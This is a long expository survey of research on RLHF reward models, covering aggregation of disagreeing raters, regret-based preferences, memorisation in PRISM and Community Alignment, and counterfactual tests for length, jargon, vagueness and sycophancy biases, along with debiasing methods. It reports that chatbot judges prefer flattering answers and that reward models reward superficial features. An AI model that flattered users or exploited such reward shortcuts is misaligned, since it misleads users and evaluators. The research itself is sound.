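| A | 10 | 400 | 60.0% | 0.32 |
| B | 3 | 50 | 40.0% | −0.32 |
| C | 8 | 200 | 66.7% | 0.54 |
| D | 7 | 250 | 33.3% | −0.54 |

The accuracy group ranks the answers A, C, D, B, and the brevity group ranks them B, C, D, A. Forty percent of raters prefer C to A, 60% prefer it to B, and all of them prefer it to D, so C wins two thirds of its comparisons on average. The reward model ranks the answers C, A, B, D. It puts D last, which neither group does, and its scores don't rise consistently with either accuracy or brevity.

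Answer A wins 60% of the vote against each alternative, but the reward model scores C highest. It predicts that 55% of raters will choose C over A, when only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can reject an option that would win every head-to-head vote. C comes first because the data include D, an answer that everyone considers worse than C. Without D, A would win 60% of its comparisons and C only 50%.

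The survey also cites a limit to the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce countless related texts. A real reward model has to generalise from features of those texts, so its ranking may differ from the Borda order.

Borda count also ignores how much a result matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices would discourage the chatbot from mentioning the grants, even if the benefit to poorer students far outweighed the inconvenience to everyone else. The paper proves that when context is hidden, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

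### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The standard model can also be wrong about what a single person is comparing. In robotics and games, researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. When actions have predictable results, it is

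regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the agent could still collect from a state by acting optimally.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in another it moves two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability σ(4), or about 98%.

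Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and payoffs of a delivery game, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model's average prediction loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement is modest, and neither model predicts people's choices well. With about 180 preferences or more, both models led to near-optimal policies. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often.

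A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if people do judge by regret. The standard method would then learn each action's optimal advantage instead of its reward. An action's optimal advantage is its expected return minus that of the best available action. It depends on what the agent can do next, so it can change in a new environment even if people's goals stay the same.

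The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, have predictable results and end the task. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows the answer. In a longer conversation, an annotator may prefer a clarifying question because it makes a better answer possible later.

### Reward models that allow for disagreement

One response to these problems is to have reward models represent disagreement instead of averaging over it. A conditional reward model takes the missing context as input, such as who is judging or what they want. In the four-answer example, the single score predicts 60% of the labels correctly, while a model given each rater's group could predict all of them.

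Conditioning helps only if the reward model uses the context. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* by stating the preference in the prompt. Each of their 1,097 instances contains four responses in different styles and a prompt tailored to each. In an instance about armed robbery, a prompt for a precise legal definition should favour a terse, formal response, and a prompt for a workshop with teenagers should favour a longer, casual one. Every prompt also has two paraphrases.

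A reward model that ignored the stated preference would rank the four responses identically every time, so it would choose the right response in 50% of pairs and pick the best of four in 25% of cases. Among 24 openly available reward models, the highest scores were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on best-of-four, so the best models do respond to stated preferences, but unreliably. The model with the highest score on pairs ranked all four responses identically across the three paraphrases in only 57.95% of cases. The model with the highest best-of-four score, a much larger language model that wrote out its rankings, kept the same ranking in only 16.34%.

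Language models wrote both the responses and the preferences in this test, and the responses differ only in style. Zhou and Li therefore provide no evidence on whether reward models can adapt to people's moral or political values.

Personalisation is another form of conditioning. In Community Alignment, annotators differed most on whether they preferred responses with paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's preference on this feature from up to 16 conversations improved the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by at most 1.1%. The researchers did not personalise political or value-laden features, to avoid creating echo chambers, so broader personalisation might improve predictions more.

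When nobody has recorded the context, a distributional reward model can still estimate how much the score varies with it. One version by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. Developers can then rank responses by a low percentile instead of the mean. A response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 beats one with 0 and 0.5 on the mean, but loses at the first percentile, by −3.65 to −1.16.

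They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
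| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one when they ranked responses by mean score, so representing the disagreement did not by itself reduce the preference for harmful answers. The improvement came from the developers' decision to penalise responses with widely varying scores. The penalty works here because a harmful but useful answer scores well by one standard and badly by the other.

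A wide distribution of labels does not show why they vary. Two groups with firm, opposed standards can produce the same spread as annotators answering at random. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that developers should check whether people's preferences are stable before modelling the differences between them. Developers could start by giving annotators a small set of repeated items, which takes little extra labelling.

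## What reward models memorise from two human preference datasets

A reward model can memorise a label that follows no general pattern. If a choice was arbitrary, other people's comparisons don't help the model predict it, but the model can still get it right after training on that pair. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured how much reward models depend on having trained on a pair to get its label right, and looked for features that distinguish the memorised pairs.

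### Counterfactual memorisation

Their measure comes from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For a preference pair, it is

memorisation = average P(chosen preferred) with the pair in training − average P(chosen preferred) with the pair held out.

Suppose someone chose a one-line answer over a detailed one. Twenty reward models trained on this pair give the one-line answer an average probability of 0.90. Five models that never saw the pair give it 0.70, 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55, an average of 0.55. Memorisation is the difference between the two averages, 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. If the first of those five models had given 0.20 instead of 0.70, memorisation would be 0.45, so a single training run can noticeably change the score.

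The difference between the training and held-out probabilities does not show whether the models were right. A pair with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95 has the same memorisation, 0.03, as a pair with 0.33 and 0.30. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analyse both probabilities as well as the difference.

A reward model that outputs only a score cannot reproduce its training text, so memorisation here means something else. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) studied the separate problem of whether a policy would reproduce its reward model's training data, and found the risk to be low.

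### PRISM and Community Alignment

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 chatbots, often about values or controversial subjects. Up to four chatbots answered each opening message, and the person rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The chatbot with the highest rating then wrote both replies at each later turn. The researchers told the chatbots to use at most 50 words, to keep length from influencing the ratings. Verhoeven and colleagues derived 57,900 preference pairs from these ratings.

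*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset designed to fix a weakness in datasets like PRISM. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that 21 language models tended to express similar values, so people choosing between ordinary replies often had no chance to show a different preference. They therefore had one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write replies that deliberately expressed diverse values. At the opening turn, people chose the best of four replies, three of them written this way and one a default reply. Verhoeven and colleagues used the English conversations of about 770 people in India and the United States. They paired each chosen reply with each of the three others, which gave 137,000 pairs in total.

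### Twenty-five reward models for each dataset

The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The researchers trained them with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and add new ones, here about 2% of the total. For each dataset, they trained 25 models on different subsets, and every pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was left out of the other five.

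Verhoeven and colleagues held out people instead of single pairs, so when a pair was missing from training, everything else that person had labelled was missing too. A large gap between the two probabilities can therefore mean that the model memorised the pair, or that it learned the person's tastes from their other conversations. They think the second explanation probably matters little, because memorisation varied more among one person's pairs than between people.

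Most pairs had high probabilities whether or not the model had trained on them, and few were strongly memorised. To explain the differences between pairs, the researchers used software and language models to annotate each reply with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness, and whether it complied with the request. They added information from the datasets, such as which chatbot wrote the reply and who rated it. They then used a small neural network to predict each pair's training probability, held-out probability and memorisation from these features.

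On pairs left out of this regression, the features explained 56% of the variance in training probability for PRISM and 63% for Community Alignment. They explained 52% and 38% of the variance in held-out probability, and 39% and 33% of the variance in memorisation. Some of the unexplained variance is probably noise, because each pair had only five held-out models.

Shapley values divide the difference between each of the regression's predictions and the average prediction among the features. If the average prediction is 0.10 and the prediction for one pair is 0.30, the difference of 0.20 might be divided into +0.12 for the chatbot, +0.10 for the strength of the preference and −0.02 for length. The table gives the average size of these contributions, ignoring sign, for the main groups of features.

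| Group of features | PRISM: training | PRISM: held-out | PRISM: memorisation | Community: training | Community: held-out | Community: memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote each reply | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
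| Facts about the person | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

### Strong preferences

In PRISM, the training probability rose with the gap between a person's two ratings, but the held-out probability hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models use their capacity for memorisation on easy pairs. In their view, an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the difficult or controversial ones.

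The training method may have produced this result in PRISM, because it told the reward models how strong each preference was. Following Llama 2, the researchers added a margin m of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to the loss, with larger values for wider rating gaps:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

At a score gap of 2, training pushes to widen the gap with a strength of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12 without a margin and 1 − σ(1) = 0.27 with a margin of 1. It therefore pushes more than twice as hard on the strongest preferences. The paper prints the margin with a plus sign, which would have the opposite effect, but it also quotes the Llama 2 developers' finding that the margin helps when the two responses clearly differ and hurts when they are similar.

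Preference strength was still the best predictor of memorisation in Community Alignment, where the loss had no margin because the dataset has no ratings. But the researchers estimated strength there from how much people agreed when they saw the same replies. Because the reward model isn't given any information about who is choosing, the loss is lowest when its probability for a reply matches the share of people who prefer it. The model's training probability for the majority's labels therefore rises with agreement, even if it memorises nothing about individuals. The model also can't memorise both sides of a controversial comparison, which the ideal would require.

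A strong preference may still be hard to predict. Someone with firm political views may rate one reply 95 and another 10, while their neighbour does the reverse. The flat held-out probabilities in PRISM fit this explanation. The PRISM raters studied by Ghafouri and colleagues often changed their ratings of similar material, so many small gaps between ratings may be noise, which also makes weak preferences poor candidates for memorisation.

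### Chatbots and recruitment waves

In PRISM, which chatbot wrote each reply had the largest average effect on memorisation. The reward models weren't given the chatbots' names, so any effect must come through the style or content of the replies. When a popular chatbot's reply lost to a less popular chatbot's, the training probability fell moderately and the held-out probability fell much further. The models apparently learned to score popular chatbots' replies higher and had to memorise the exceptions.

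That expectation may be reasonable. The reward models ranked the 21 chatbots much as people did, with a Kendall's τ between 0.81 and 0.85 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). A chatbot may be popular because its answers are more accurate or more helpful, and a reward model that detected those qualities would also favour it. The regression can't distinguish this from a reward model favouring the chatbot's phrasing, because none of its 84 features directly measures accuracy.

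The chatbot's identity also explained only 2% of the variance in memorisation on its own, compared with 21% for the strength of the preference. The first place of chatbot identity in the table therefore depends on how it combines with other features.

A fixed ranking of chatbots would still be a poor substitute for judging replies. Kirk and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than overall.

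Community Alignment avoids differences between chatbots, but it may contain a similar cue. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues offered people one default reply and three written to express particular values. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with 25% by chance. A reward model could learn to recognise default replies in the dataset's opening turns. The regression had no feature for default replies.

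Of the facts about people in Community Alignment, education mattered most. Memorisation was high for people with at most a secondary education, who supplied 22% of the pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics. They differed in how they were recruited, as almost all of them came from a second round that targeted less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this trait.

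The evidence for that is weak. Almost everyone in the second round had at most a secondary education, so the data can't separate the effect of education from that of recruitment. The reward models did worse on this group even for pairs they had trained on, and worse still for held-out pairs. Unusual tastes, less consistent choices, or too few similar people in the training data could each cause this without the models learning to recognise the group.

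### Length and compliance

Length and complexity affected the held-out probability more than the training probability. In PRISM, despite the 50-word limit, the reward models tended to be right about unseen pairs when people had chosen the longer reply, and had to memorise pairs in which people had chosen the shorter one. The pattern was less clear in Community Alignment, where the number of words or word pieces had a weak positive relationship with held-out probability and the number of sentences had a weak negative one.

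The reward models also did better when the chosen reply complied with the request and the rejected one didn't, and much worse when people had preferred a refusal. Refusals were too rare in Community Alignment to test. In PRISM, pairs with a disclaimer in the chosen reply were memorised more. Both sets of reward models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the chosen reply accepted the user's framing without question, so they had no general default towards flattery.

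Verhoeven and colleagues call the reliance on length and compliance overgeneralisation, but the same pattern would appear if the model had learned a useful rule. If the longer reply wins 60% of the time and a model has no other information about a new pair, it is correct to give the longer reply a 60% chance of winning. If training also lets the model memorise the exceptions, length will affect its predictions less on pairs it has seen, as in PRISM. In their own analysis, Kirk and colleagues found that people rated longer replies somewhat higher and refusals lower, although these and other surface features explained only 6% of the variance in ratings. To show that a reward model overuses length, researchers would have to compare how much length affects the model's predictions for new pairs with how much it affects people's choices on the same pairs.

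### Features from the data, and a larger model

A list of 84 features reflects what the researchers expected to matter, so they also trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between replies, following Movva and colleagues. They added a task that trained its features to predict whether a pair was strongly memorised. In PRISM, long, neutral and compliant replies were typical of the pairs that reward models got right with or without training. Strongly memorised pairs tended to have brief chosen replies, some of a single word. Pairs with middling probabilities often involved partisan answers to political questions, where the better reply depends on who is asking.

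These results agree with the regression on length, but they are tentative. The feature for brief replies was active in almost every PRISM pair, so its weights may partly reflect how common each type of pair is. The Community Alignment features hardly distinguished memorised pairs from others, and the researchers struggled to reproduce the features that Movva and colleagues reported.

Llama-3.2-3B, a model three times the size, gave similar results on PRISM. It memorised slightly more, and the same groups of features predicted which pairs it memorised. However, this check used fewer training runs, and both models came from the same family. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models' biases vary with the language model they start from, so models from another family could behave differently.

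The training set-up also limits how far the amounts of memorisation apply elsewhere. The researchers used low-rank adapters, which earlier studies found memorise less than full training does. But the researchers also deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although one gave the best validation results. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 65% to 63% for PRISM and from 72% to 69% for Community Alignment. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation.

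### Telling a shortcut from a legitimate cue

A cue is legitimate to the extent that it helps a reward model detect what people value in a reply. It is a shortcut if the model keeps following the cue even when it no longer indicates what people value. As in the correctness-and-length example, overall accuracy doesn't distinguish legitimate cues from shortcuts, so researchers should report accuracy separately on pairs in which people preferred the reply from the less popular chatbot.

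PRISM would allow a more precise test, because some chatbots' popularity changes with the subject. People favoured Zephyr-7B more often in controversial conversations than in unguided ones. A reward model that judges the replies themselves should do the same, whereas one that has only learned to recognise a popular chatbot's writing would favour the same chatbot in both. Researchers could also leave one chatbot's replies out of training and check whether the model still ranks them as people do.

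These tests don't show which property of the text the model responds to. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures style more directly. It compares how probable a reply is under one language model with how probable it is under a panel of others, and checks whether rewards rise with the difference. This is still a correlation, so to establish a cause, researchers have to rewrite a reply in another chatbot's style, keep its content the same, and see whether the score changes, much as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates features such as wordiness.

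## Changing one feature at a time to see what moves the score

The memorisation study could not show whether reward models overuse length, because longer replies in a dataset also differ from shorter ones in other ways. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by changing one property of a response and keeping the rest the same. For a prompt x, a response y and an altered version y′, the effect on the score is r(x, y′) − r(x, y). In the correctness-and-length example, one extra unit of length raises the (1, 3) model's score by 3c, although the annotators don't care about length. Researchers can't assume that real people are indifferent to length, so they also have to ask people which version they prefer.

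### Making a pair that differs in one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues ran this test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature, taking those for length, structure and jargon from LMArena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research that call for specific answers.

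The language model GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to exaggerate one feature. The instruction was to change nothing else, but a model asked to lengthen an answer may also polish the grammar or alter the tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used a protocol from *RATE* (2024), in which the model rewrites the answer a second time to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original.

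Suppose the reward model gives the original answer 2.0, extra length adds 0.4, and GPT-4o's polish adds 0.5. The long rewrite scores 2.9, so comparing it with the original would put the effect of length at 0.9. The second rewrite is short but keeps the polish, so it scores 2.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of length, 0.4.

The errors cancel only if both rewrites have the same side effects. In the paper's sample pair for length, the short version says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so it also contains more information and more technical language. In a sample pair for vagueness, the vague answer is organised under headings and the specific one is in ordinary prose. A reward model that gives higher scores to structured text could score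 the vague answer higher because of its headings.

The appendix also gives the wrong GPT-4o instruction for undoing list structure. The instruction printed there is to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers did use that instruction, both answers in a structure pair could be lists.

### How reward models compared with people

Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The judges were paid online workers, except for the vagueness pairs, which the researchers judged themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated skew and miscalibration. The reward model's skew is the share of pairs in which it gives the exaggerated version the higher score, and people's skew is the share in which the majority chose that version. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the majority disagree, and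 it can be high even when the two skews are equal. For example, if people choose the exaggerated version in only the first 50 of 100 pairs and the model scores it higher in only the last 50, both skews are 50% but miscalibration is 100%.

The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. On average, the models preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the vaguer response in about 61%, also far more often than people did. They preferred the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, so the models were close to neutral on jargon while people disliked it. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, which is worse than guessing.

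By contrast, the reward models and people preferred the more structured response about equally often (89.5% of pairs for the reward models), and miscalibration was only 12.6%. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering response slightly less often than people did, although they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Three chatbots acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering response in roughly 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

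Some of the disagreement reflects noise in the human judgements. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, after dropping ties and three-way splits. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes called a tie. The actual rates were 71.9% for length, 74.1% for sycophancy, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. On length and sycophancy, a reward model could predict the average person's preferences well and still often disagree with the majority of three.

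### Tracing the preference to the training data

To find out where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, the features correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 on average, and with people's choices at −0.12. The researchers conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in their training data.

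Skew exaggerates this amplification, because even a tiny difference in score counts as a full preference. Suppose a reward model learns only that lists win 65.5% of the time. Given two responses with the same content, it will score the list 0.64 higher every time, since σ(0.64) is about 0.655. Its skew will be 100%, even though its predicted probability matches the training data. Comparing that probability with the share of people who choose the list would show whether the model relies too much on structure.

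The imbalance also doesn't show that anyone chose a response because of its list format, since the lists in the training data may have had better content. The explanation fits jargon poorly, because the reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time even though it had a small advantage in the training data. Training new reward models on data without the imbalance and repeating the test would give stronger evidence.

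### Scores that barely depend on the question

A reward model can also fail to respond to a difference that should change its score. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by changing the question instead of the answer. It pairs similar instructions that have different correct responses, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. The reward model should score "Random Access Memory" higher than "Read-Only Memory" for the first question and lower for the second.

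They drew the pairs from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase. Response consistency is the share of cases in which the right response beats the other one for a given instruction:

r(instruction A, response A) > r(instruction A, response B).

Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, scored 53.6% on average, compared with an estimated 82.8% for people. On ordinary test pairs from the same datasets, the reward models' label accuracy was 75.6%. If the test used each pair in both directions, a model that ignored the instruction would score 50% on response consistency, because it would always prefer the same response. The reward models did little better, so they probably judged ordinary pairs largely by general signs of quality.

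The paper's other measure, instruction consistency, keeps the response fixed and tests whether it scores higher with its own instruction than with the similar one. The reward models achieved 49.4% and people 81.7%. This result is weaker evidence against the models because it compares scores for different prompts, and ordinary training doesn't necessarily put those scores on the same scale.

Training on examples of this kind improved both measures substantially but left ordinary label accuracy almost unchanged, so the usual test would not have revealed either the fault or the repair. Shen and colleagues also trained one chatbot with the repaired reward model and another with the original. People preferred the first chatbot's answers in 42.2% of comparisons and the second's in 31.1%. The first chatbot's answers were more useful but hardly more factual.

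### Training on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation uses altered responses as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for Skywork pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature. They then used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response and kept the chosen response as the preferred one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the existing reward models further on them, sometimes mixing in 250 ordinary LMArena pairs.

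In the correctness-and-length example, a pair with the difference (1, 0) becomes (1, −3) when the rejected response is made three units longer. Training on this pair raises the correctness weight and lowers the length weight. The method therefore requires developers to know which feature is spurious, be able to add it to a response, and be confident that it should be penalised.

The table shows the change in percentage points for each feature, with 95% confidence intervals.

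| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance. The reward models chose longer responses less often after training, but their agreement with people about length barely improved. Scores on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, stayed almost the same. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the skew for jargon to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%. It reduced the skew for length to 45.2%, still well above people's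 33.7%.

GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, apparently with the same rewriting instructions. The reward models may partly have learned to recognise text produced by those instructions, so a fairer test would use responses written by people or other language models.

The slight deterioration for structure and sycophancy is probably overcorrection, as the paper suggests. The reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, and every new pair taught them to favour the features less. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, train on ties, which avoids pushing the preference past zero. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in the spurious feature, and each response counts as the winner half the time. If m is the gap between their scores, the loss is

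−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0. Training therefore stops pushing once the model is indifferent to the feature. Moya and colleagues apply this to implicit reward models, and developers still need a known way to alter the feature. Ties would also be wrong for structure, because people weren't indifferent to it.

### Separating features inside the reward model

Developers can't write counterfactual pairs for a feature they haven't noticed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which doesn't require developers to name any features. It encodes the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response, h, as two smaller vectors. The "causal" vector z_c is meant to hold what determines people's preferences, and the "non-causal" vector z_n everything else. The reward model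 computes its score from z_c alone.

Training combines several objectives:

- The scores computed from z_c must predict the preference labels, as in ordinary Bradley–Terry training.
- A penalty limits how much information z_c can carry about h.
- A decoder must be able to reconstruct h from z_c and z_n together, which prevents the encoder from discarding information altogether.
- A second predictor, the adversary, tries to predict the labels from z_n. The encoder receives the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, so it learns to remove from z_n whatever helps the adversary.

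Another penalty keeps z_n from growing without limit. On dialogue data, CausalRM's label accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On four other dialogue datasets, CausalRM averaged 62.3% and the standard model averaged 59.7%.

To test resistance to a spurious feature, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test data, 30% of both chosen and rejected responses had the phrase, so it did not indicate which one was preferred. The standard reward model's accuracy fell to 59.2%. A model that normally scores 70.6%, but always picks the response with the phrase when only one has it, would get about 62%, so the standard model apparently relied heavily on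 the phrase. CausalRM's accuracy fell only to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but the phrase neither flatters the user nor agrees with anything.

It is unclear why CausalRM resisted the phrase, because its objectives treat a cause of the labels the same as anything else that predicts them. In the correctness-and-length example, length predicts every label. The adversary would use length, so the encoder would remove it from z_n, and the reconstruction objective would then push it into z_c. Only the limit on information in z_c discourages the encoder from keeping length there, and that limit could just as well remove correctness. InfoRM, an earlier method with a similar limit but no adversary, lost 4.0 points in the same test, compared with 11.4 for the standard model and 1.7 for CausalRM. The limit may therefore account for most of the protection.

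*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the legitimate features can be recovered if developers have an indicator of the spurious one, such as response length, and the data vary enough. Without an indicator, the proof relies on differences between annotators. Suppose one annotator judges by correctness and length, and another by correctness and tone. The method keeps correctness, the only feature they share, and discards the others. If both relied on length, the labels would not show that length was spurious.

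The proof also assumes that every annotator uses all the legitimate features. In the earlier example with four answers, one group cared only about accuracy and the other only about brevity. The groups have no feature in common, so the method would discard both reasons. Ng and colleagues' experiments cover only the case with a known indicator.

### When length or structure is a good reason

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) starts from a list of features to suppress. Its method, PRISM (unrelated to the PRISM dataset), measures each feature and penalises the squared correlation between that feature and the reward model's scores. It adds a second penalty based on how similar the two responses in a pair are. The features include length, variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o's ratings of sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Including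 helpfulness is odd, since a good reward model's scores should correlate with it.

The reward model's scores had near-zero correlations with length, tone and sycophancy, but the model was still unreliable when style was misleading. The hard questions of RM-Bench pair plainly written correct answers with wrong answers in a more attractive style, and the model preferred the correct answer only 46.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

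*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a preference pair less weight in training when the reward model's scores depend on surface features such as length or formatting, rather than penalising the features themselves. Before training, it uses fixed rules to make versions of each chosen response without certain surface features. During training, it measures how much the lead in score over the rejected response changes when one of these versions replaces the chosen response. If the lead falls from 2.0 to 1.6, the pair's weight drops from 1 to 0.6. If the rejected response comes out ahead, the weight can drop to the minimum of 0.1. On the hard RM-Bench questions, this method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a small reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one.

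Developers still have to choose which surface features the rules remove. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may sometimes remove useful content. When that happens, the method gives less weight to pairs that the reward model judged for good reasons. The same happens if an annotator chose a response because its numbered steps were easier to follow.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines an edit as harmless only if the responses keep their substantive content and people still prefer the same one. A reward model is unstable on a pair of responses if at least one such edit reverses its choice. Checking every edit with people is expensive, but researchers who check none can mistake a model's reasonable reaction to lost information for a bias.

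The prompt can also make style a legitimate reason to prefer a response. RMGAP tests stated style preferences, so a reward model that had learned to ignore tone and length would do no better than guessing. On its pairs, a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.66%, and a newer Skywork model on the same base scored 67.99%.

Researchers can test whether a reward model favours long answers regardless of the request by scoring the same long and short answers under two prompts, one asking for detail and the other for brevity. If the long answer scores 2 points higher under both prompts, the model is giving a fixed bonus for length. If it scores 2 points higher when the prompt asks for detail but 1 point lower when the prompt asks for brevity, the model is responding to the request.

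## Sixty-nine distribution shifts and the influence of pretraining

A reward model that responds properly to one kind of request may still fail when the task changes. Developers rely on reward models to generalise across tasks whenever they train one on answers that people can check and then use it on answers that people can't. Nobody can measure a reward model's accuracy on answers that nobody can check, so Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, measured transfer between tasks with known answers. They hoped that methods that work on these tasks would also work when the answers can't be checked.

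### Training on one task and testing on another

Each shift in GENIES consists of a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. In almost every pair of responses, one follows the instruction and the other clearly doesn't, so the intended reason for the label is always the same. ChatGPT wrote much of the data. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average.

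The main reward model was LLaMA-30B, one of Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, with a new, randomly initialised output layer. The researchers trained it with low-rank adapters on at most 650 pairs at a time. They tested that generation of language models, so their numbers are not estimates for current ones.

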